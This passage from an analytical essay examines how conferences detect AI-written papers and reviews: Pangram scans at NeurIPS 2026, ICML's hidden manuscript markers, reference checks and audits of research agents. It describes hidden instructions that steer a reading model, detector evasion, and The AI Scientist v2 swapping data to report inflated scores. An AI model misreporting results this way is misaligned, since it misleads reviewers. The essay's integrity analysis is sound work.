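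Two things reduce the writer's advantage. First, evasion can damage the text. After Li and colleagues trained generators to evade detection, about a quarter of the reviews they generated for Nature Communications and PeerJ papers failed the quality check, compared with almost none before training. Second, a venue can keep its choice of detector secret and scan more than once. Submissions can't change after the deadline but detectors can improve, so a conference could scan the same papers again months later. That might support an investigation, but it would be too late to save reviewers any work.

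### What writers do in practice

These experiments show how well a determined writer can hide the use of a model, but many writers probably don't try. Huang and colleagues ran one of their detectors on monthly samples of preprints containing mathematical proofs, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 0.01% of older passages. In mathematics papers, the share of prose passages it flagged rose from essentially zero before 2023 to 23.1% in August 2026, and the share of proofs it flagged rose to 17.6%.

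However, a rising flag rate doesn't show how many AI-written passages went undetected. Authors also have little reason to disguise AI text in a preprint, because posting one doesn't usually involve passing a detector. The incentive is much stronger at a conference that rejects papers based on detector scores. There, the people most likely to use a humanizer are those who submit generated papers in bulk, since it adds little to their costs. Detection could then work well against careless authors but fail against those who burden reviewers most. Direct measurements of how many authors use humanizers seem to be lacking.

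Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Controlled experiments have shown that writers can evade many kinds of detection, but hardly any study has followed a real venue as it introduced a detector, its authors adapted, and it changed its rules in response. The closest evidence is a comparison of journals with and without AI policies, which found that detected AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in both. This could mean that authors ignore the policies. It doesn't show that they evade detection, since evasion should have slowed the growth at journals with policies. Even whether authors ignore the policies is uncertain without knowing when the journals adopted them and what the trends were before then.

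Marker words may have declined in real papers because writers adapted, but developers could also have caused the decline by changing how their models write. A venue could get better evidence by scanning several years of submissions with the newest version of its detector and counting the papers that this version flags but the version in use at the time had passed. A sharp rise in that count after the venue began rejecting papers based on detector scores would suggest that authors had learned to evade the detector.

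## What happened when conferences acted on detector scores?

The fullest record of a conference acting on detector scores comes from the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026. Its chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, mainly because of Pangram's scores, and published their tests and thresholds. ICLR had faced similar complaints about AI-written papers and reviews some months earlier, but it used detectors only to decide what its area chairs should examine more closely.

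### The first scan at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS track required people to write their papers themselves and limited AI to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". When submitting, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The chairs argued that heavy use of AI brings little benefit in a paper meant to make an argument, and that the text can drift from what its authors meant. The rest of the conference was more lenient. The main track did not require authors to document editing help, according to *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026), a proposal for how venues should treat detector results as evidence.

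The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the submissions with its default windows, passages of 250 to 350 words that it scores separately. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) got the maximum score of 100%, meaning Pangram flagged every window. This surprised the chairs, because Pangram had classified only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. They therefore ran it on several other collections, including papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

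| Papers | At least half of windows flagged | At least 90% flagged | All flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The FAccT 2022 papers were the control, since they predate ChatGPT. A detector that gave 2% of human-written papers a high score would have had about a 4% chance of giving none of these 159 papers a high score. The same version of Pangram produced one false positive on 5,000 PNAS abstracts, which is stronger evidence of a low false positive rate. Together, these results make it unlikely that Pangram gave high scores to many papers whose authors had used no AI.

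The chairs attribute the high rate in their track partly to a general rise in AI use and partly to something specific to the track. Part of the reason is probably that position papers need no experiments, so a model can produce a complete one from a short request. The comparison with ICLR and FAccT is also somewhat unfair because those papers had all been accepted, and reviewers may have rejected many AI-written ones.

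### Shorter windows and ten test papers

A detector can flag a 300-word window when a model wrote only part of it. To locate AI text more precisely, the chairs tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words. They first measured how much accuracy they would lose with the shorter windows, using ten "position papers" that ChatGPT had written.

| Window size | Average score of the ten ChatGPT papers | Share of them scoring at least 90% |
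| --- | --- | --- |
| 250–350 words | 100% | 100% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 70% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0% |

With the chosen 100-word windows, the share of real submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share with the maximum score fell from 28.2% to 2.2%.

The shorter windows also pushed three of the ten fully generated papers below 90%, and none of the ten reached 100%, so that fall does not mean that most of those authors had been wrongly accused under the longer windows. The share of submissions with at least half of their windows flagged fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%. The chairs were willing to miss more generated papers in order to make fewer false accusations.

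They also needed to know whether Pangram would flag the editing that their rule allowed. They drew a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and ran twelve tests on the passages using GPT-5.5. Ten tests covered kinds of AI use, from proofreading to writing the whole passage. In one of the other two, they inserted chatbot phrases into human text, and in the other they removed between 5% and 95% of a human passage and had the model complete it. Pangram flagged the clearly barred uses but none of the permissible ones, apparently including borderline cases such as heavy copy-editing and translation. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less.

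### Why Karr and colleagues found the opposite

The chairs' result seems to contradict Karr and colleagues, who found that Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts from before ChatGPT, but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | NeurIPS chairs | Karr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to the model | Correct only spelling and grammar, or only local clarity and phrasing; heavier edits tested separately | Rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like", with at least some changes |
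| Model | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Detector | Pangram 3.3.2 | Pangram 3.2 |
| Text | 100-word passages | Whole abstracts, about 180 words on average |
| Number of human originals | 10 | 642, of which 306 predate ChatGPT |
| What counted as a flag | Probability above 0.75 | Score of 0.5 or more |

If Pangram had a 64% chance of flagging each edited passage, it would flag none of ten only about once in 27,000 tries, so chance alone can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is the instruction, since Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite, which the chairs would probably have classed as heavy copy-editing. But the chairs apparently got no flags on heavy copy-editing either, so the other differences must matter too. Pangram has less evidence to use in a 100-word passage, as the chairs' own window test showed. The choice of model may also matter, because Saha and colleagues found that Pangram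 labelled reviews polished by one model as AI ten times as often as those polished by another. The cut-off is a less likely cause, because the flag rate in Karr and colleagues' test barely changed between cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6.

Ten passages are enough to rule out a 64% error rate under the chairs' conditions, but not a much lower rate that would still matter. A detector that flagged 20% of proofread passages would flag none of ten about one time in nine, and one that flagged 3% would flag none about three times in four.

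The chairs' rejection rule offers some protection here, because it required a score of at least 80% or 90% in most cases. Suppose a 6,000-word paper has 60 windows and Pangram wrongly flags each with a probability of 20%. If the mistakes were independent, the paper would practically never reach 80%. But they are not independent, since one author probably edited the whole paper with one model and one prompt. The chairs needed to know how often a whole paper polished within the rules would score 80% or more. They already had 159 human-written papers from FAccT 2022, and could have estimated this directly by polishing each one in full with several models and scoring the results.

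### 178 rejections and 123 requests for proof

The chairs combined the scores with authors' declarations and with evidence from their other submissions.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 80% | An author had several solo-authored papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
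| Rejected, normally without appeal | At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

(With 100-word windows, 12.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, which is about 123 papers, yet only 77 appear in the first row. The other 46 or so are probably in the second row. The 123 papers in the last row are a different group that happens to be the same size.)

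These thresholds were lenient compared with the scan, which flagged at least half of the 100-word windows in about 600 papers. The chairs acted on 301, so roughly 300 heavily flagged papers went on to review in a track that barred AI-written text. If the detector was right about them, most of their authors broke the rule without consequence. The partial-completion test gives some reason to trust the detector, since Pangram ignored small amounts of AI text.

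The chairs gave the 123 papers' authors until 15 June 2026, about two weeks, to send a dossier with a link to an online copy of the paper and its version history. They had to mark a "pre-AI" version showing that they had developed the substance themselves, a "post-AI" version from just after the model's heaviest edits, and the version they submitted. They also had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterwards. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence.

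NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded. Those figures would have been the best available evidence on how often a score between 80% and 90% is misleading, though an appeal could have failed only because the authors had kept no drafts.

### Who should have to prove what?

The chairs often could not distinguish responsible heavy users of AI from rule-breakers, and they defended the request for evidence by arguing that the research community should not bear the burden of telling them apart. The practical case for this is strong, because authors can save drafts with almost no effort, while reviewers have no way to reconstruct how someone else wrote a paper. At the ICLR average of four reviews per paper, the 178 rejections would have saved about 700 reviews.

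But authors learned of the requirement too late. When they submitted, the rule required a statement and an attestation but did not mention version histories. An author whose writing program kept only the latest file could have followed the rule and still had nothing to send. The chairs expect such records to become routine, and this objection would largely disappear if a venue announced the requirement before the submission deadline.

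The dossier also assumes that the author used AI. Someone who used none has no "pre-AI" and "post-AI" versions to compare and would have to rely on the chairs accepting other evidence. The dossier doesn't quite test the rule either. An author who had a model rewrite every sentence but keep the ideas might satisfy the chairs, even though that goes well beyond copy-editing.

The 22 rejections at the 50% threshold, which applied to authors who declared no AI use, are harder to judge. It is reasonable to treat authors more strictly if they used AI and declared that they had not, because the false declaration was itself a breach. But an author who truthfully declared no AI use and whose prose happened to score 60% would also be rejected without an appeal, while one who admitted using AI and got the same score would go on to review. The FAccT control suggests that few human-written papers score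 that high, so there may have been no such case among the 22. Allowing appeals would have taken the chairs little effort and given any such author a chance to contest the rejection.

The second row, with 79 papers, is the largest group of rejections. Other evidence about an author raises the probability of a breach. But using it means that two papers could both score 85% and only one be rejected, because one of its co-authors had another paper rejected. That co-author's conduct is weak evidence about people who had no part in the other paper.

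### ICLR used scores to direct attention

In November 2025, ICLR authors complained about reviews that looked machine-written, including one with 40 apparently AI-generated questions. Graham Neubig offered a bounty on Twitter for an analysis. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so Pangram could scan all of them. Emi reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Naddaf, in Nature, gave the total number of reviews as 75,800.

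Pangram also ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022 and classified none as fully AI-generated, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited. Errors on reviews that people wrote alone can therefore explain almost none of the 15,899 flagged reviews. Polished reviews are a bigger worry, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model on their writing. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of carefully polished reviews as AI. If that rate applied and people had polished every review that a model did not write, about 1,900 of the 15,899 flags would be mistakes, or 12%. With careless prompts the rate was around 20%, so 20,000 reviews polished that way would account for 4,000 of the flags, or a quarter. The true share of generated reviews was probably somewhat below 21%, but still large.

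Emi found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores on average, and concluded that reviewers were letting the model judge the paper. He argued that the scores of AI and human reviews should match if the model had only reworded reviewers' opinions. But reviewers who use a chatbot may be less expert or more hurried than those who don't, and so more lenient, in which case their scores could be higher anyway. The pattern suggests that reviewers delegated their judgement, but it doesn't establish that any one reviewer did. Although Emi wrote that the aim was not to call out individual offenders, Pangram published all of its results on a public website.

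In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR said it would use detectors to identify suspect papers and reviews. Because of possible false positives, it said it would act on a paper only if an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who had posted very poor LLM-generated reviews could have their own submissions rejected.

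The organisers then warned area chairs about reviews that both of their detectors had classified as entirely machine-generated. In its retrospective, ICLR compares this with its usual practice of pointing out very short reviews, which area chairs also treat as one sign of low quality. Reviewers who are repeatedly flagged for low-quality reviews lose their place in the reviewer pool.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations, but the size of the reduction depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each wrongly flags 1% of human reviews. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 1 in 10,000, or about 8 of 76,000 human reviews. If their mistakes were identical, both would flag 760. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, one for each language model in their study, and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. In total, 11.9% of human abstracts were flagged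 by at least one detector, which suggests partial overlap, since unrelated mistakes would have produced about 21% and identical ones 1%. Those detectors shared a training method, so the mistakes of two commercial detectors may overlap less. Requiring agreement also means missing more generated reviews. If two detectors each miss 10%, up to 20% would escape being flagged by both.

The arrangement depended on area chairs having time to check flagged reviews. ICLR's 1,634 area chairs were responsible for about 47 reviews each. If the two detectors had agreed on as many reviews as Pangram flagged, each area chair would have had about ten to check. The retrospective does not give the number of flagged reviews or how often area chairs agreed with the flags. A leak makes the effect even harder to judge. During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released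 the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR froze the discussion, restored the earlier scores and assigned new area chairs, who had to work out how the discussion would probably have ended.

A wrong flag did much less damage at ICLR than at NeurIPS. If the detector flagged a careful review that the reviewer had polished with AI, the area chair could read the review and ignore the flag. But a fluent generated review with no obvious falsehoods could also pass, even if the reviewer had never read the paper.

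### What a score can prove under a given rule

A detector's accuracy over thousands of texts does not establish what its score shows about any one of them. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses this problem after a writer alleged that a model had produced a prize-winning short story. Conference chairs face a harder question, because they need to know whether an author broke a rule, and a detector estimates only whether a person or a model wrote the text.

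Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia illustrate the gap between detector scores and venue rules with two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which most venues allow. The other breaks most venues' rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but then personally writes every word of the review. A detector would give the first reviewer's text the higher score. Whether a high score is evidence of a violation therefore depends on the venue's rule.

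| Rule | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI-generated text at all | The author broke the rule | Whether the detector made a mistake |
| Copy-editing only (NeurIPS position papers) | A model wrote or heavily rewrote much of the text | Whether the model drafted the text, or edited or translated it |
| Any use, if disclosed (ICLR 2026 authors) | The author broke the rule, if they disclosed nothing | Whether the paper is sound |
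| Reviewers may polish their text but not delegate judgement | A model chose much of the wording | Who formed the opinion, and whether the reviewer uploaded a confidential paper |

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose treating detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the author followed the rule, and the alternative is that they broke it. The relevant false positive rate is then the share of rule-following authors whom the test flags, including those who used AI as the rule allows. By this standard, the FAccT control and the PNAS test measured errors on only some of the authors who complied with the NeurIPS rule. The chairs' only evidence about the rest came from the ten edited passages.

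That unknown rate matters a great deal. The following table shows how many of the roughly 123 papers that scored at least 90% would be mistakes, assuming 800 of the 969 authors or teams at NeurIPS followed the rule.

| Share of rule-following papers that score at least 90% | Mistakes among the 123 | Share of the 123 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02%, Pangram's rate on unassisted PNAS abstracts | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |
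| 1% | 8 | 7% |
| 3.1%, Pangram's rate on polished reviews | 25 | 20% |
| 5% | 40 | 33% |

The true rate is probably well below 3.1%, because few of the 800 will have had a model polish the whole paper, and a paper reaches 90% only if nearly all of it is flagged. I would guess the great majority of these rejections were correct under the rule, but the published tests don't rule out a dozen mistakes.

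Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia are more pessimistic about detection in general, because most of a detector's flags can be wrong when violations are rare. But violations were evidently common in the NeurIPS track.

They also want a venue to decide, before it sees any cases, what rate of false accusations it will tolerate, arguing that nobody can choose the number honestly afterwards. The NeurIPS chairs changed the window size after seeing the first scores, and set score thresholds without stating a tolerable error rate. In the chairs' favour, the new window size reduced the number of papers at risk.

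The framework also ranks evidence by how much of the writing process it reveals. The text alone is the weakest kind, a structured disclosure adds something, records of drafts and approved tools add more, and a nearly complete log of the work can settle the matter without any statistics. The chairs rejected the 77 papers in the first row of the decision table on the text alone. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would have a venue respond in steps, starting with a request for clarification and imposing a sanction only after people have examined the case, never on a detector's report alone. At NeurIPS, people would have had to examine all 301 cases, about 60 for each of the five chairs and assistant chairs who signed the announcement.

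Their scheme is a proposal, and they concede that it is hard to carry out. The most informative records, such as logs of reviewers' keystrokes kept to catch delegation, are also the most intrusive. Disclosure is easier to implement, but authors who suspect that declaring AI use invites scrutiny will declare less. A venue can counter that by telling authors in advance how it will use their declarations. The NeurIPS thresholds were more lenient for declared use than for undeclared use, but the chairs published them only after authors had made their declarations.

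## Can a venue check something easier to prove than who wrote the text?

Nobody can confirm a detector's score from the text alone, so some venues look for a specific fault that a person can verify, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. An author accused of inventing a reference can answer by producing the paper. These *targeted checks* do not estimate how much of a text a model wrote, and each catches only people who committed that fault.

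### Markers hidden in manuscripts

Conference organisers control the file that reviewers receive. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, used this to catch reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews. They hid an instruction in each manuscript telling any language model that read it to include a certain phrase in its review. If a reviewer submits a review that a chatbot wrote from the file, the phrase should appear in it.

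The organisers draw the phrase at random for each paper, which protects reviewers against false accusations. Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of marker: a set opening for the review, with 1,200 possible wordings; a rare technical term from a list of 1,000; and an invented citation that combined one of 9,999 common American surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024, which gives 109,989 possibilities. Reviewers who write their own reviews know nothing of the draw. If one of them uses a citation from the list, the chance that it is the one drawn for that paper is 1 in 109,989, whatever the reviewer's first language or style.

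A conference tests tens of thousands of reviews, so the risk of a false accusation adds up even when each chance match is rare. Rao and colleagues therefore control the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of falsely accusing even one reviewer among all those tested. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated probability by the number of tests. To keep the error rate at 5% over 10,000 reviews, the probability of a chance match in each review could be at most 1 in 200,000. For the citation marker it is 1 in 109,989, so with this correction and this many reviews the conference could never accuse anyone.

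Rao and colleagues designed a test that avoids this problem without assuming anything about how people write. A human review that contains no phrase from the list cannot match any draw, which leaves room for improvement. If 100 of the 10,000 reviews each contained one citation from the list, the probability of any false match would be at most 100/109,989, or about 0.09%.

When the researchers gave models a marked file and asked for a review, the models followed the instruction and included the invented citation in 98.6% of reviews on average. More than 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another model paraphrased them, and the test produced no false positives on over ten thousand reviews. A conference would catch a smaller share of the reviewers who use AI, because not all of them submit a model's answer unchanged.

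### 795 reviews at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the method in 2026. Reviewers chose between two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding the paper and polishing the review. ICML applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy. The chairs drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, and the hidden instruction was to include both in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

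The list contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A human review containing ten of the phrases would contain 45 pairs and have about a 1 in 320 million chance of matching. Over 30,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be roughly 1 in 10,000. The ten phrases and the 30,000 reviews are my assumptions, but the chairs' calculation for the reviews written under the ban also gave 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer had not simply mentioned finding the marker.

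| Outcome at ICML 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Flagged reviews, all by people who had agreed to use no AI | 795 |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews and removed from the pool | 51 |
| Flagged reviewers who were reciprocal reviewers for a current submission | 398 |
| Papers desk-rejected as a result | 497 |

(The chairs first gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506 and corrected it on 26 March.)

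A marker shows that a model processed the file and that some of its output reached the review, which is enough to establish a breach if the reviewer promised to use no model at all. It would prove much less under the permissive policy, where a reviewer might have asked a model to explain the paper and borrowed a sentence. ICML acted only on reviews written under the ban.

The penalty is harder to defend than the evidence. ICML rejected papers because of how one of their authors had reviewed someone else's work, so co-authors who had broken no rule presumably lost their submissions too. Some of those papers already had a full set of reviews, and area chairs had to replace the reviews that ICML deleted. Still, a conference has few other ways to penalise an unpaid reviewer, and removal from the reviewer pool could reward someone who never wanted to review.

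The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviews written under the ban must be higher. The marker also misses some reviews. In the chairs' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, which is below the average in Rao and colleagues' experiments. The chairs concede that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers.

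### Objections to hidden instructions

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions into its 2026 submissions to enforce a ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from two reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey said that hidden instructions might filter out some bad reviews but would not fix the larger problems of peer review, and that reviewers get too much of the blame.

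Auer found the hidden text in a paper and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, as some do to get favourable reviews from chatbots. He withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The family-wise error rate does not include these mistakes because it counts only false accusations against reviewers.

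NeurIPS replied individually to reviewers who noticed the instructions and told them not to penalise the papers. It said that discussing the method in detail would make it less effective. But a general notice that any hidden text came from the organisers would have protected authors with little loss of effectiveness. ICML's use of markers was public for almost the whole review period, and the conference still caught 506 reviewers.

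The wording of the NeurIPS markers may also matter. One phrase quoted in The Transmitter, "The claims of the paper", is something many people would write unprompted. A common phrase can still work as a marker if the organisers draw it at random from a long list and require other phrases with it. If every paper carried the same few phrases, the statistical guarantee would not apply, and matches would prove little.

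Nihar Shah, who worked on the method with Rao and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible". He says researchers overwhelmingly supported ICML's action because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. His impression may well be right, but he helped invent the method, and people who dislike it may be less likely to tell him. Auer's objection about trust seems weaker at ICML, where reviewers had a choice of rules and the chairs enforced only the rule each reviewer had accepted.

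### References to papers that do not exist

A model that writes a bibliography from memory can invent plausible papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The number of nonexistent references rose sharply after researchers began to use language models, reaching at least 146,932 in 2025. These references were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

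ICLR made invented references its main ground for acting against AI misuse in its 2026 submissions. Software extracted the references from each paper and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. ICLR says this search had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

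The human checks were essential because papers have many references, and Yin's audit implies an average of about 44. If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine references, about 36% of papers would have at least one false alarm. Over 19,525 submissions, that would mean checking some 8,600 references by hand, or about five for each of ICLR's area chairs. This is manageable because looking up a title takes minutes and usually gives a definite answer, whereas an area chair who examines a suspicious review has to judge its quality.

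ICLR also looked for references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". These cases are less clear because someone has to decide when a wrong year or a garbled author list becomes egregious, and a person can make such mistakes without help from a model.

The preprint server arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, bans authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in May 2026. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. He reasons that readers cannot trust anything else in such a paper. Authors may still use AI tools. According to The Next Web, a section chair must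 confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and TechSpot adds that authors can appeal before the ban becomes final.

Accounts of the penalty differ slightly. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich set out the policy in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. In that version, after a one-year ban, an author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). He said that suspended authors can request reinstatement after a year, and that arXiv asks some of them, depending on the reason for the suspension, to submit peer-reviewed work first. After three such papers, there is typically no further restriction.

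arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main sanction to the collaboration itself. In a small team, though, one person's unchecked bibliography could suspend everyone. Yin found that invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams, so these authors would probably bear most of the penalties.

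Dietterich's inference is also stronger for some papers than for others. A table of placeholder data undermines the results directly. One invented reference out of 44 shows that nobody checked that reference, but the experiments could still be sound.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The large number of invented references in Yin's audit supports their doubt. Sigurðsson says that tools are available, but they take a lot of work to test and deploy, and soon go out of date as AI systems change and authors react.

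The easiest way to pass a reference check is to look up every reference before submitting and correct any faults, which is what the venue wants. Disguising machine prose to get past a detector, by contrast, does not improve the paper. But a reference check finds only references that do not exist. Spotting a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain takes a reader who knows the literature. Models that can search the literature while they write should also produce far fewer made-up references, so a clean bibliography is weak evidence of who wrote a paper or how carefully.

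### Code and logs

The drafts that the NeurIPS chairs requested from some authors record how a paper was written. Code and logs record how the research was done, and for papers by automated systems they may reveal faults that aren't apparent from the text. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studies two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can each carry out a machine learning project and write it up without human help.

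They gave the systems an invented puzzle, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. In one experiment they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data of its own making, rather than training on the test data. The finished papers sometimes did not mention this, so a reviewer would have seen only an excellent result.

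Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They offered each system five candidate experiments, then reversed the test results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change and chose it 49% of the time afterwards. This resembles running many experiments and publishing the luckiest, which makes a method look better than it is. A paper produced this way can omit the discarded experiments, but the logs include them.

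To test whether an auditor could catch such faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge each project twice. The table shows how often it was right. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | From the paper alone | From the paper, logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
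| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the runs with the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The improvement is large, but the auditor still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions have a particular fault. The auditor would catch about 78 of them and flag 270 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. Reviewers could use it to decide where to look, but a venue could not reject papers based on its flags alone. Newer models would probably do better, but Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand, and real ones may be subtler. No auditor could detect faults that leave no trace in the logs.

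Luo and colleagues recommend that venues require complete logs and code for any research that an AI system carried out autonomously. The venue then has to trust logs that the authors supply. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, propose sealing the records while the work is under way. Their system stores each version with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also fixes the criteria for success before the test. In one project they followed, the test failed and the project's stopping rule ended the work, although its operators would have preferred to continue. A seal can show that nobody changed a record later, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with.

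Logs can also reveal who the authors are, which is a problem for double-blind review. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes logs that replace every prompt and answer with its hash and leave out timestamps and file locations. A reviewer can confirm that a given output belongs to a given input without learning who produced it. But the hashes also hide what the system tried and discarded, which Luo and colleagues' auditor needed to read. Venues that want both anonymity and a useful audit would probably need someone outside the review process to read the full logs.

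Checking all this also takes time. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that such records are worthwhile only if they reduce reviewers' work and do not become another file to ignore. It suggests keeping lightweight identifiers for most files and detailed evidence for selected claims. Software can do part of the checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors declare what their code should reproduce. An AI agent then runs the code and decides whether to ask the authors for an explanation or a correction. The declaration prevents some false alarms, for instance when authors have already said that part of the data is confidential. Auditors also have to check that the agent recalculated a result rather than copying a number stored with the code.

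Such checks don't help with a position paper or a mathematical proof, which may have no experiment to log. They also favour automated research in one respect, because a system can record every step it takes while a person working at a bench cannot.

### Measuring what the author contributed

Desai and colleagues asked chatbots to judge who had the ideas behind a text. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) instead measures how much the author added, even if a model wrote the prose.

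Their method, VOLM, compares a document with what a model could write from the task description alone. For a peer review, the task description is the paper, the reviewing guidelines and the rating scale. The method then works in steps:

1. A model writes a reference document from the task description.
2. Software reduces both documents to lists of plain facts, which removes most of the original wording.
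3. The model writes new documents from each list, and the software measures how probable their words are to a model that has seen only the task description.
4. If the new versions of the author's document are significantly less probable than those of the reference, the software removes some facts from both lists and repeats the comparison.

The score is the share of facts that must be removed before the difference disappears. If a news article yields 20 facts and the difference disappears once 14 are removed, the score is 14/20 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the model could have produced similar content unaided.

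Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 100 news articles, using each headline as the task description. The median score was 0.7 for articles that people wrote and 0.0 for articles the model wrote from the headlines. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back barely changed this pattern, which is encouraging for authors who write in another language and translate with a model. Articles from a different model or a humanizer scored between the two groups, although nobody had added any ideas to them. Sharma and colleagues think traces of style still affected the scores.

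The scores are too unstable for decisions about individual authors. Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which facts to remove, and the two resulting rankings of the human articles agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. A stronger model has learned more and could write more without help, so the same article would probably score lower against it.

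Applying the method to research papers raises further difficulties. A reviewer starts from a paper that the conference also has, but an author starts from a question that nobody else has written down. A short description of the topic would make almost any paper look original, while a detailed one would give away the paper's ideas. Invented results would also count as new information, while a careful replication that confirms an expected result might score close to zero. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, school essays that students had written without a model scored lower than news articles, probably because the essays contained few unfamiliar facts.

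VOLM is therefore not a targeted check like a reference search, because nobody can confirm a score of 0.2 by looking something up. An author accused of contributing too little would find it as hard to respond as one accused on the basis of a detector's score. VOLM might be more useful to area chairs as a guide to which reviews contain points that a chatbot would not have made.

### The careful machine-written paper

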